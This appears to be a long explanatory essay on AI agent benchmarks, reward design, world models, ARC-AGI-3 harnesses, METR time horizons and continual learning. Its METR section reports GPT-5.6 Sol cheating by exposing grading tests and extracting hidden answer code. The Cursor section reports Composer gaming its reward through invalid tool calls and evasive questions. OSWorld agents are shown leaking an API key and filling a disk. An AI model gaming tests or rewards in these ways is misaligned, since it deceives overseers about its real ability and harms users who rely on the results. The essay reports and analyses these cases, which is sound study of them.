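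The test uses two scores, according to Epoch AI. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints it passes. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. When the test launched in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It scored 83.5% on the shorter OSWorld-Verified tasks.

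The two scores together show that failures cluster. If an agent had an independent 55% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would fully complete only about one task in ten million. The actual agent completed one in five. An early mistake that spoils many later checkpoints, as in the case without recovery above, could produce this pattern, but so could a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

Other results in *OSWorld 2.0* look like compounding errors too. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task of more than 163 minutes. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. They were mostly competent at clicking and programming, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through and guessed when they should have asked the user.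 Longer tasks may also be harder for reasons other than length, which could explain part of the decline.

This is only indirect evidence for Patel's argument. Low scores show that long computer tasks were hard in June 2026, but not that a lack of replayable practice made them hard. The test's websites are copies that reset, so a developer could in principle use similar ones for training. *CUA-Gym* provides better evidence because it varied the supply of practice, from 10 environments to 80, and measured the result.

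Scores rose quickly after the launch, but the rise is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% for that model, which shouldn't be compared with the earlier 20.6%. Comparing it with 54.8% isn't fair either, because OpenAI used the August version of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners, lists binary scores for newer models on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

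| System | Binary | Partial | Version of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, in *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% | June |
| Claude Opus 5, from Snorkel AI | 31.43% | 68.31% | Not labelled |
| Claude Opus 5, another entry from Snorkel AI | 44.33% | 77.67% | Not labelled |
| GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | — | 72.6% | August, offline tasks only |

The two entries for Claude Opus 5 differ by 13 points, although both use the model's highest effort setting. Steel.dev, which tracks these scores, warns that the June and August versions have different tasks and grading. Full completion has probably improved a lot since June, though exactly how much is uncertain, and the best systems still left more than half the tasks incomplete. Patel predicted this improvement, but the scores can't show how much of it came from practising in copies.

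### Rewards that leave something out

More practice helps only if the reward measures what people want. In **reward misspecification**, the reward leaves out or mismeasures something important, so an agent can earn a high reward for bad work.

*OSWorld 2.0* includes an example of how a task score can miss harm. An agent had to upload a software project to GitLab, a code-sharing site. It succeeded but exposed a secret API key, a kind of password for software, that was in one of the project's files. In another task, an agent found that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, but it still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and eventually filled the disk.

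The benchmark reports such side effects separately from task completion, so the problem shows up as a high task score next to a failed safety check. These were tests rather than training runs, but a developer who used task completion as the only reward would reward a run that leaked the key as much as one that didn't. Training would then make every action in the leaking run more likely, including the leak.

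Another kind of misspecification gives credit for the wrong answer. The benchmark's designers give the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, with a checker that tests only the places along the way, so a driving route through the same places would pass. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 30 produce a walking route, 40 produce a driving route and 30 fail. The measured success rate is 70%, but only 30% of the attempts give users what they asked for. If training removes the failures and keeps the other two in the same proportion, the measured rate rises to 100%, but the true rate only to 43%. A developer who watched only the training curve would think the training had succeeded, but would find the problem by reading a sample of the routes.

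A checker can also be too strict. It might reject a correct spreadsheet because of a harmless formatting difference, which would train the agent to avoid a good solution.

Generating tasks automatically adds its own risk. Wang and colleagues found that if one coding agent prepares both the finished example and the reward, the reward tends to check whether the solver followed the procedure used to build the example. In the firm's case, it might look for an entry named "CN-180" because the example contains one, and reject a correctly balanced ledger that uses another name. They therefore gave the two jobs to separate agents. The agent that writes the reward can see the task and the computers before and after the work, but not the scripts that prepared them. Other models then vote on the quality of each task, and a capable model attempts it to check that the reward matches real success.

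To catch side effects, a reward also has to account for what else changed. *Fara-1.5* compares a site's database before and after each run that changes data, and a language model judges whether the changes are the ones the task required. Applied to a copy of the firm's ledger, this comparison could catch an assistant that paid the right bill but also deleted an invoice. It wouldn't catch a harm that doesn't change the database.

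## Choosing actions in unfamiliar tasks

The firm moves to a ledger program that the assistant never practised on, and the program has no manual. The assistant's policy still gives a probability to every click, but training shaped those probabilities in other programs. To reconcile the account, the assistant has to find out what the buttons do, work out which sequence of clicks leads to a balanced ledger, and notice when the sequence isn't working. With frozen weights, it can use only its context and whatever the harness stores to do this.

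### When to try something new

Say the assistant knows one way to import bank lines, and it always matches 60% of them to invoices. The program also has an import button the assistant has never pressed. The button matches either 90% of the lines every time or 10% every time, with both equally likely.

If only one import is left, the known way is better, with 0.6 against an average of 0.5. If ten are left, the known way earns 6 in total. Trying the new button first, and then keeping whichever is better, earns on average

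½ × (10 × 0.9) + ½ × (0.1 + 9 × 0.6) = 4.5 + 2.75 = 7.25

The experiment helps because the assistant can use what it learns nine more times. With n imports left, experimenting yields 0.75n − 0.25 and not experimenting yields 0.6n, so the experiment is worthwhile with as few as two left (1.25 against 1.2). Delaying it by one import lowers the total by 0.15.

If a bad try does damage, the answer depends on how much. Suppose that in the bad case the first press also scrambles some old entries, so it loses L instead of earning 0.1. With ten imports left, the assistant should press the button only if L is below 2.4, the value of four ordinary imports. A backup or an undo button lowers L, which makes exploring less risky. If a button's results vary from one press to the next, the assistant can't tell from a single try which case is true.

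A real program has many more than two buttons. To keep track of its options, an agent can draw a map in which each distinct screen is a point and each action is an arrow to the screen it leads to. The map shows which actions remain untried, and two routes to the same screen end at the same point. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) applies this method to puzzle games that come without instructions. The contest allowed up to 96,000 steps in a game. That much trial and error would be unacceptable for a bookkeeping assistant working in a live ledger.

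### Planning with a world model

A **world model** predicts the results of actions, including ones the agent has never tried, which a map of past attempts doesn't cover. Researchers use the term broadly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among the systems called world models. In reinforcement learning, the term usually refers more narrowly to an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′.

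An agent with such a model can compare plans before it acts. It works backwards, giving each situation the value of the best action available there:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next situations, and r is the immediate reward. Suppose the assistant has matched a payment to the wrong invoice. A successful correction is worth 1, and each action subtracts 0.1 for the time it takes. Correcting the entry straight away works half the time, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Opening the audit log first doesn't fix the entry, but it raises the chance of success to 0.9, so the two-step plan is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An assistant that considered only the immediate reward of each action would never open the log.

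The plan depends on the model being accurate. If the log actually raises the chance to 0.55, the longer plan is worth 0.35 and the assistant should have skipped it. Errors also build up over a long prediction, as they do over a long job. An agent can limit their effect by carrying out a step or two, comparing the result with the prediction, and planning again. A mismatch can reveal a failure long before the month-end total comes out wrong.

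### Treating several steps as one

Searching for a long plan also takes a long time. With five possible actions at each of 12 steps, there are about 244 million sequences to compare. Reinforcement learning researchers shorten the search with **options**, which are multi-step actions that a planner treats as single actions. An option consists of the situations where it can start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. "Import the bank lines" could start at the home screen, click through four screens, and stop when the import finishes or an error appears. If the assistant has five options of four steps each, a 12-step plan is a sequence of three options, and there are only 125 sequences to compare.

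The value of an option o that lasts k steps is

Q(s, o) = expected value of [discounted rewards along the way + γᵏ × V(situation where it stops)]

where γ is the discount factor from reinforcement learning. The drawback is that the best plan may leave an option halfway through, and a planner that never interrupts its options won't find it. The stopping condition matters too. An import routine that stops only on success could keep clicking indefinitely after an error.

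### Whether a general agent has to contain a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly. Gato, which learned to copy recorded actions and has no separate planning model, gives this view some support. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody built one into it. The proof makes these assumptions:

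- The environment has a finite number of situations, and the agent sees the current one completely.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- Some sequence of actions can lead from any situation to any other.
- For goals with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices alone, by giving the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose pressing "refresh" on the bank feed works with some probability p. A tester gives the agent the goal of making refresh work either at most r times in ten presses or more than r times. The agent has to pursue one of these outcomes, and its actions reveal which.

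If p is 0.3, the chance of at most 2 successes is 38% and the chance of at most 3 is 65%. The best possible agent therefore chooses "more than" when r is 2 and "at most" when r is 3. A tester who sees this switch can infer that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 presses, a switch at r = 30 narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306. The tester recovers the whole table of transition probabilities by repeating this for every action in every situation.

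For an imperfect agent, the theorem limits the error in each recovered probability:

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If p = 0.3 and an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 100 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07. The limit is almost the same for an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate on goals with up to 1,000 sub-goals, so even an unreliable agent needs an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

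The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If p is 0.001, the limit for the first agent is about 0.005, five times the probability. An assistant could meet the standard without having learned that a certain kind of payment goes wrong one time in a thousand.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for goals the agent must reach with its very next action. For those, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, and its choices don't show how likely that action is to work. In a small experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agent broke the fourth assumption by failing completely at some goals. The model's average error fell as the agent mastered longer goals.

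None of this shows that an agent uses the model to plan. Its choices contain the information, but it might never run a simulation. The theorem also doesn't show that a particular language model has an accurate world model, because someone would first have to establish that it meets the competence assumption. The other assumptions don't hold for the firm's books. The assistant can't see its suppliers' records, suppliers change their habits, and there may be no sequence of actions that recovers money sent to a thief. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

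Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise across real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning to predict the world it acts in. A developer can leave out an explicit model of that world, but the agent still has to learn the same information.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the third edition of Chollet's puzzles, tests these abilities with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and built later levels out of ideas from earlier ones.

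The score depends on how many moves the agent needs the first time it meets a game. For each completed level,

level score = (human moves ÷ agent's moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed that level, and a cap limits the credit for beating it. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human figure scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15.

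Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 moves for each. An agent completes the first level in 10 moves, the second and third in 20 each, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%, although it completed three levels. Blind searching earns almost no credit under this formula. Thinking time doesn't affect the score, though, because the formula counts only moves that affect the game.

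Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model when the test came out in March 2026, scoring 0.50% in the April revision of the paper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games using the foundation's Standard harness.

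Astra's notes show that it built models of the games as it played. It recorded objects, coordinates and rules in its own shorthand. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Each entry stands for a change to a mechanism, much as an option stands for a group of steps. In a separate run, ARC Prize let Astra write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to navigate, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on screen.

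### What the harness contributes

The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, which uses the context-management features OpenAI built for its own models. This harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

By contrast, the official harness, when OpenAI examined it in July, discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work from a record of its moves and any brief notes it had written. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. OpenAI found that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again at every turn.

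| Model, at its "max" reasoning setting | Official or Standard harness | With reasoning kept and history condensed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% came from Astra's "high" setting. Both the model and the retained reasoning made a large difference. Retaining the reasoning added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra, while changing the model from Sol to Astra added 49 points without the retained reasoning and 60 with it. OpenAI ran the Sol tests, and the two rows use different games, but the public games are easier, so that difference can't explain Astra's lead.

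TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts more emphasis on the harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. TNW also points out that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, took one score from each harness.

TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline goes too far. The adapter returns the model's own earlier reasoning to it and contains no strategy for the games. In a different experiment, researchers studied three public games and then built harnesses that did contain strategy. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Much of the ability in the successful run came from the researchers, whereas in Astra's adapter run it came from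 the model using its own earlier reasoning.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. For this test, the accounts from ARC Prize and OpenAI both suggest that the scores depend on memory instead.

The Standard harness suits comparisons between models because it treats every company's model alike, though its score partly reflects how well a model takes notes. The adapter is closer to how customers use the model, and it is arguably fairer for comparisons with people, who also kept their train of thought between moves. On the adapter at the "max" setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. People still cost far less, at about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, while that Astra run cost about $315 per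 game (its total cost divided by the 55 games in the set).

It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games were. The designers believe that developers had effectively trained their models for the two earlier editions, by accident or on purpose. During one test, Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code correctly although the prompt never mentioned it. Keeping the new games private prevents models from memorising them, but developers could still train models on large numbers of similar examples, as Roitblat described. ARC Prize also cautions that its games are closed and deterministic, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

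Later results are higher still. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the provider adapter and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The competition score measures something different because entrants could design their systems for this test.

ARC-AGI-3's games are also two-dimensional and turn-based. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and controlling a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it in games it hadn't trained on, including ASKA, a Viking survival game. But people tell SIMA 2 what to do, so those tests don't measure whether it can discover the goal itself.

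### How long a task an agent can complete

An ARC-AGI-3 game usually takes a person a few minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on longer tasks, mainly in software. Its main measure is the **50% time horizon**. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert takes.

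According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. With h = 8 hours and b = 1, the agent succeeds at half of the 8-hour tasks, 80% of the 2-hour tasks and 20% of the 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only 2 hours. The horizon measures difficulty in human time, and the agent itself may finish much faster.

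These estimates stayed fairly stable when METR (2026) revised its task set in January, and the new horizons for 14 models generally fell within the old margins of error. But METR (2026) later found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

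| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating runs can change the result substantially. Suppose an agent attempts long tasks ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. As a result, the curve crosses 50% at a different task length under each rule. For Sol, dropping the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

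A run in which the agent cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so the usual rule of counting cheats as failures may understate Sol's skill. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The usual rule is still the most useful for the firm, because an assistant that balances the ledger by typing in whatever figure is missing has failed at the job, however capable it is.

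METR released new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also tested models on work that is harder to check. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

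Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He interprets data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI as showing much shorter horizons on real research tasks. He also says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Research at an AI company isn't typical work either, but Naam's explanation applies widely. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and many tasks in real jobs can't be marked that way.

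The firm can make a rough measurement of its own. It could time the bookkeeper on 30 past jobs of different lengths, have the assistant attempt a copy of each job several times, and have the bookkeeper mark the results without relying on the ledger's automatic checks. If the assistant completes most of the 20-minute jobs but few of the 3-hour ones, the firm can keep its assignments short, regardless of the model's published horizon.

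## Deciding whether the agent must keep learning after deployment

Suppose the assistant does well on copies of the firm's past jobs and starts work in June. The firm can leave it as it is, pay a developer to retrain it now and then, or let it keep learning as it works. Leaving it as it is makes sense if nothing it could learn on the job would improve its decisions.

Checkers is the clearest example of a task where an agent may not need to keep learning after deployment. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and their program never loses. Behdin and colleagues argue that most deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, but they make an exception for this one because learning wouldn't improve its win rate. Learning can't improve the result the program can guarantee, but the program might win more often against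 people who make mistakes if it learned which traps each opponent falls into. Whether it should keep learning therefore depends on whether the goal is to avoid losing or to win as often as possible.

### The big world hypothesis

Nobody has solved bookkeeping in this sense. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think most real problems are too large to solve this way. Their **big world hypothesis** is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. According to a talk summary by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, Javed said that an agent facing such a problem couldn't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. It always has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is currently dealing with.

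Suppose the firm has 600 suppliers, each with fixed habits, and the assistant can remember the habits of only 50. Each month, a different 50 send most of the invoices. If the assistant learns about 50 suppliers and stops, its knowledge is useful for one month in twelve. If it keeps replacing what it knows, it can know the habits of that month's main suppliers for most of every month, even though no supplier changes its habits.

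Researchers call it "tracking" when an agent keeps learning instead of converging on one answer. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Sutton and others in which tracking beat convergence even though the environment never changed, because the agent's observations didn't reveal the whole situation.

An assistant with room for all 600 suppliers could learn them and stop. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that more room can't solve the problem in general, because an agent is part of the world it acts in. They model the agent as a small program running inside a much larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn black or white according to a simple rule. The grid can run any program, so a finite patch of it could in principle contain an agent, but the rest of the grid would always be larger than that patch.

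In this setting, an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could on a measure called **interactivity**. Roughly, interactivity is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex but the agent can predict it from past experience. Lewandowski and colleagues measured how much continued learning reduced an agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that had stopped learning. Ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain this reduction. Deep linear networks, a simplified kind, did better as their size increased.

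The result is weaker than it sounds, because interactivity directly rewards continued adaptation. The firm doesn't need increasingly complex behaviour, only an assistant that balances the ledger. The hypothesis makes it plausible that the firm's work contains more than any model can hold, but it doesn't establish how much money the missing part is worth to the owner.

### Four ways the job can change

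The firm's work will also change over time. Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of change after deployment, and all four could affect the assistant:

- The agent's own actions change its environment. If the assistant sends a reminder a week after every due date, some customers will start waiting for the reminder before they pay.
- The environment changes for outside reasons. The bank alters the format of its statements, or the government changes a tax rate.
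- The goal changes. When the firm runs short of cash, the owner may want to pay bills on the last permitted day instead of as soon as they arrive.
- Something new turns up that training didn't cover. A supplier goes bankrupt, and an administrator writes to demand the money the firm owes it.

The last group includes "black swans", rare and very harmful events that an agent may wrongly treat as impossible, such as a new type of payment fraud.

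An agent doesn't always have to learn from experience when its job changes. The owner can tell the assistant about the new payment policy in one sentence, and a developer can update the tax rate. A fraud that could empty the account will probably do so before the assistant learns anything from it, so a limit on payments would help more. Learning from results helps most with customers who start waiting for reminders, because nobody announces that change and it shows up only in the payment dates.

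Slow wear is a similar problem for robots. Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A fixed policy eventually failed as friction built up, while a policy that kept learning maintained its performance.

### Two companies that train on live use

The software company Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' responses. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

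0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which needs actions chosen by the current version of the policy. So after each update, the company has to release the new version and collect new responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. In the same situations, the new one would make 79, and users would still accept about 30 but reject only 49 instead of 70.

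The other case is Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which has to decide which driver should pick up which passenger. Its system estimates V(s), the money an average driver in situation s will earn over the next few hours, where s includes the place and time. It then values a trip as the fare plus the change in the driver's V. Suppose a driver's V is currently $225. One trip pays $25 but ends somewhere quiet, where V is $205, while another pays $20 and ends where V is $230. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the first trip is worth 25 − 20 = $5 and the second is worth 20 + 5 = $25.

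After a match, the system adjusts its estimate for the starting point:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [fare + γᵈ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the destination, d is the length of the trip, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the $20 trip raises the estimate from $225 to $227.50. When a driver waits without a passenger, the estimate falls slightly. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above those of the previous week, then fell again a few days later.

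*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) reports that Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off across whole regions. Lyft couldn't give the new system to half of its users, because both halves would share the same drivers. While the system was on, the share of requests with no available driver fell by 13%, and passengers cancelled 3% fewer rides. Lyft estimated the gain at more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and introduced the system everywhere in 2021.

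Both companies measured their own products, and Lyft's revenue figure comes from its internal estimation models. The comparisons also don't isolate the benefit of continuing to learn. Cursor compared a new model with an old one, so one round of training on live data might have produced the same gain. Lyft compared its learning system with an older method that didn't estimate drivers' long-term value. A version that learned those values for a month and then froze them might have earned much of the $30 million. The Miami data suggest it would have done worse on unusual nights, but nobody reports by how much.

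Neither system is general. Continual learning can keep a system good at its task without enabling it to do others. Tab predicts edits and Lyft's system matches drivers with passengers, and years of further updates wouldn't enable either of them to reconcile a bank account.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent, which does a wider range of work but still only programming. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release an updated version as often as every five hours. In a test that gave different versions to different users, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

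They also describe two ways that learning from live use went wrong. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. Training therefore favoured invalid requests on tasks where the model was likely to fail, because it avoided a negative reward by making them. The reward also depended partly on the quality of the model's edits, with no penalty for code it didn't write, so the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The number of edits would have fallen sharply if the engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. In the firm, an assistant that lost points only for wrong entries might learn to leave difficult invoices for the bookkeeper.

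### When occasional retraining is enough

Most systems have no live training loop, and their developers retrain them when performance falls too far. Suppose the firm's assistant handles 1,000 transactions a month and makes 10 more errors a month for every month since its last retraining. Each error costs £5 to fix. Retraining costs C pounds and removes the extra errors. If the firm retrains every T months, its average monthly cost is

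C/T + 25T

because the extra errors cost nothing at the start of each cycle and £50T a month by the end. The cheapest interval is √(C/25) months. If retraining costs £400, the firm should do it every four months, at a total cost of £200 a month. If the price drops to £25, it should retrain every month and pay £50. Further price cuts would lead to weekly and then daily updates. On this calculation, continual learning is what periodic retraining turns into when updates become cheap enough.

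The calculation assumes that every update works and that errors build up steadily. A bad update could do more harm than months of gradual decline. A sudden change, such as a new bank format, requires immediate retraining, whatever the schedule.

Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can be a form of continual learning. They object that people usually decide when and how to retrain, so the timing depends on what those people know. They would prefer the agent to decide from its own experience. For the firm, who decides matters only if the agent would choose better than the developer.

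They suggest asking whether the system gets continuing feedback, whether it gets worse without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three are true, they say, keeping the policy fixed sacrifices performance. The second condition seems too strict, because an assistant might stay at 90% accuracy for years without getting worse, while one that learned from corrections could rise to 97%.

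The feedback condition is harder to avoid. A factory can fill a room with sensors to tell whether a robot vacuum has cleaned it properly, but in a home the robot gets only occasional signals. The bookkeeper's corrections would give the assistant regular feedback on matching payments, but the first sign of a mistake in tax treatment might be an audit two years later.

### Why the weights might stay frozen

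Even if the assistant has to adapt, its weights may not have to change. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the AI companies' case for this before arguing against it. They argue that although training a model on millions of checkable tasks takes vastly more examples than a person would need, a company pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The model's usefulness then depends on how well it learns within a session, which has been improving. A new employee may take six months to become useful, and if six months of work fitted into the context, the model could use all that experience with its weights unchanged.

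Current contexts are too short to hold six months of the assistant's work. *Transformer* puts the longest at about 1 to 2 million tokens. If the assistant reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day, it fills 2 million in ten working days, and six months would take about 25 million. Summaries might shrink that a hundredfold, to 250,000 tokens, but they have to keep the right details. For example, it might seem trivial that the printer's credit notes come a day late, but the assistant will need to know that the next time one is missing.

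Patel also doubts that a longer context would be enough. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models may get worse when users give them longer contexts than they had in training. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He also estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users. He considers this wasteful because it does little to improve the models, even though it reveals the mistakes they make in real organisations.

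The essay *Continual Learning* makes a related distinction between storing an experience and learning from it. An assistant could keep a perfect record of 300 disputed invoices and still handle the next dispute as badly as the first. Learning would mean extracting something general, such as which kinds of dispute are worth pursuing. Patel thinks changing the weights helps with this because it compresses the experience. But a model can also read 50 old disputes and write down a general rule, so the distinction doesn't show that the rule has to be in the weights.

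The argument for changing weights is stronger when the lessons come from many customers. The firm's notes can cover its own printer, but no single context can hold the experience of a million firms. A developer could still collect the records it has permission to use and train the next model on them, as Cursor does every few hours, so the companies' case depends on how much value is lost between releases.

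Behdin and colleagues agree that learning in context can in principle count as continual learning, but they consider it an open question whether a finite context is enough for an agent to explore and work out which of its actions led to a reward.

### Predictions about continual learning

The argument attracted wide attention in 2025. In April, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that agents would come to learn mainly from their own long-term interaction with the world rather than from human data.

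In June, according to Transformer, Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him several months later. Amodei said in August that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, later predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

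Others doubted that continual learning needed a separate solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claimed only that language models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. His claim is compatible with Patel's view that such models would fall short of general intelligence.

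By June 2026 Patel was saying more specifically that lessons from deployment had to return to the weights, and he still described this as the next big breakthrough. Sutton and Javed are also still working on the problem, now at their new company, Oak Lab, which they discussed in October 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and their target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" and that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because no simulator is as complex as the world. But the gains from practice in copied applications, described earlier, show that simulated experience can at least be useful. The podcast interview is not evidence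 that Oak Lab's plans will work.

Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as continual learning and what counts as satisfying. If only changes to the weights count, as Transformer says, the evidence up to October 2026 is mostly against him. In the call for papers for an August workshop, *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026*, the organisers still hoped to enable learning during use "one day". They included Sutton and Javed, who have long considered current methods inadequate, so this isn't independent confirmation. The best evidence for Douglas is Composer, whose weights Cursor can update from live use several times a day. But engineers designed and run that process, and it covers only one kind of work.

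Under the broader definition in *Continual Learning Exam*, agents with lasting notes and skills were already continual learners in 2026. But even the best of them failed more than half of the exam's assignments, so continual learning was not yet a solved problem.

The essay *Continual Learning* concludes that nobody can forecast AGI while continual learning shows no measurable progress. Its evidence is that GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, but the scoring gave no credit for notes. A measure that counted notes could show a trend, so the conclusion is too strong.

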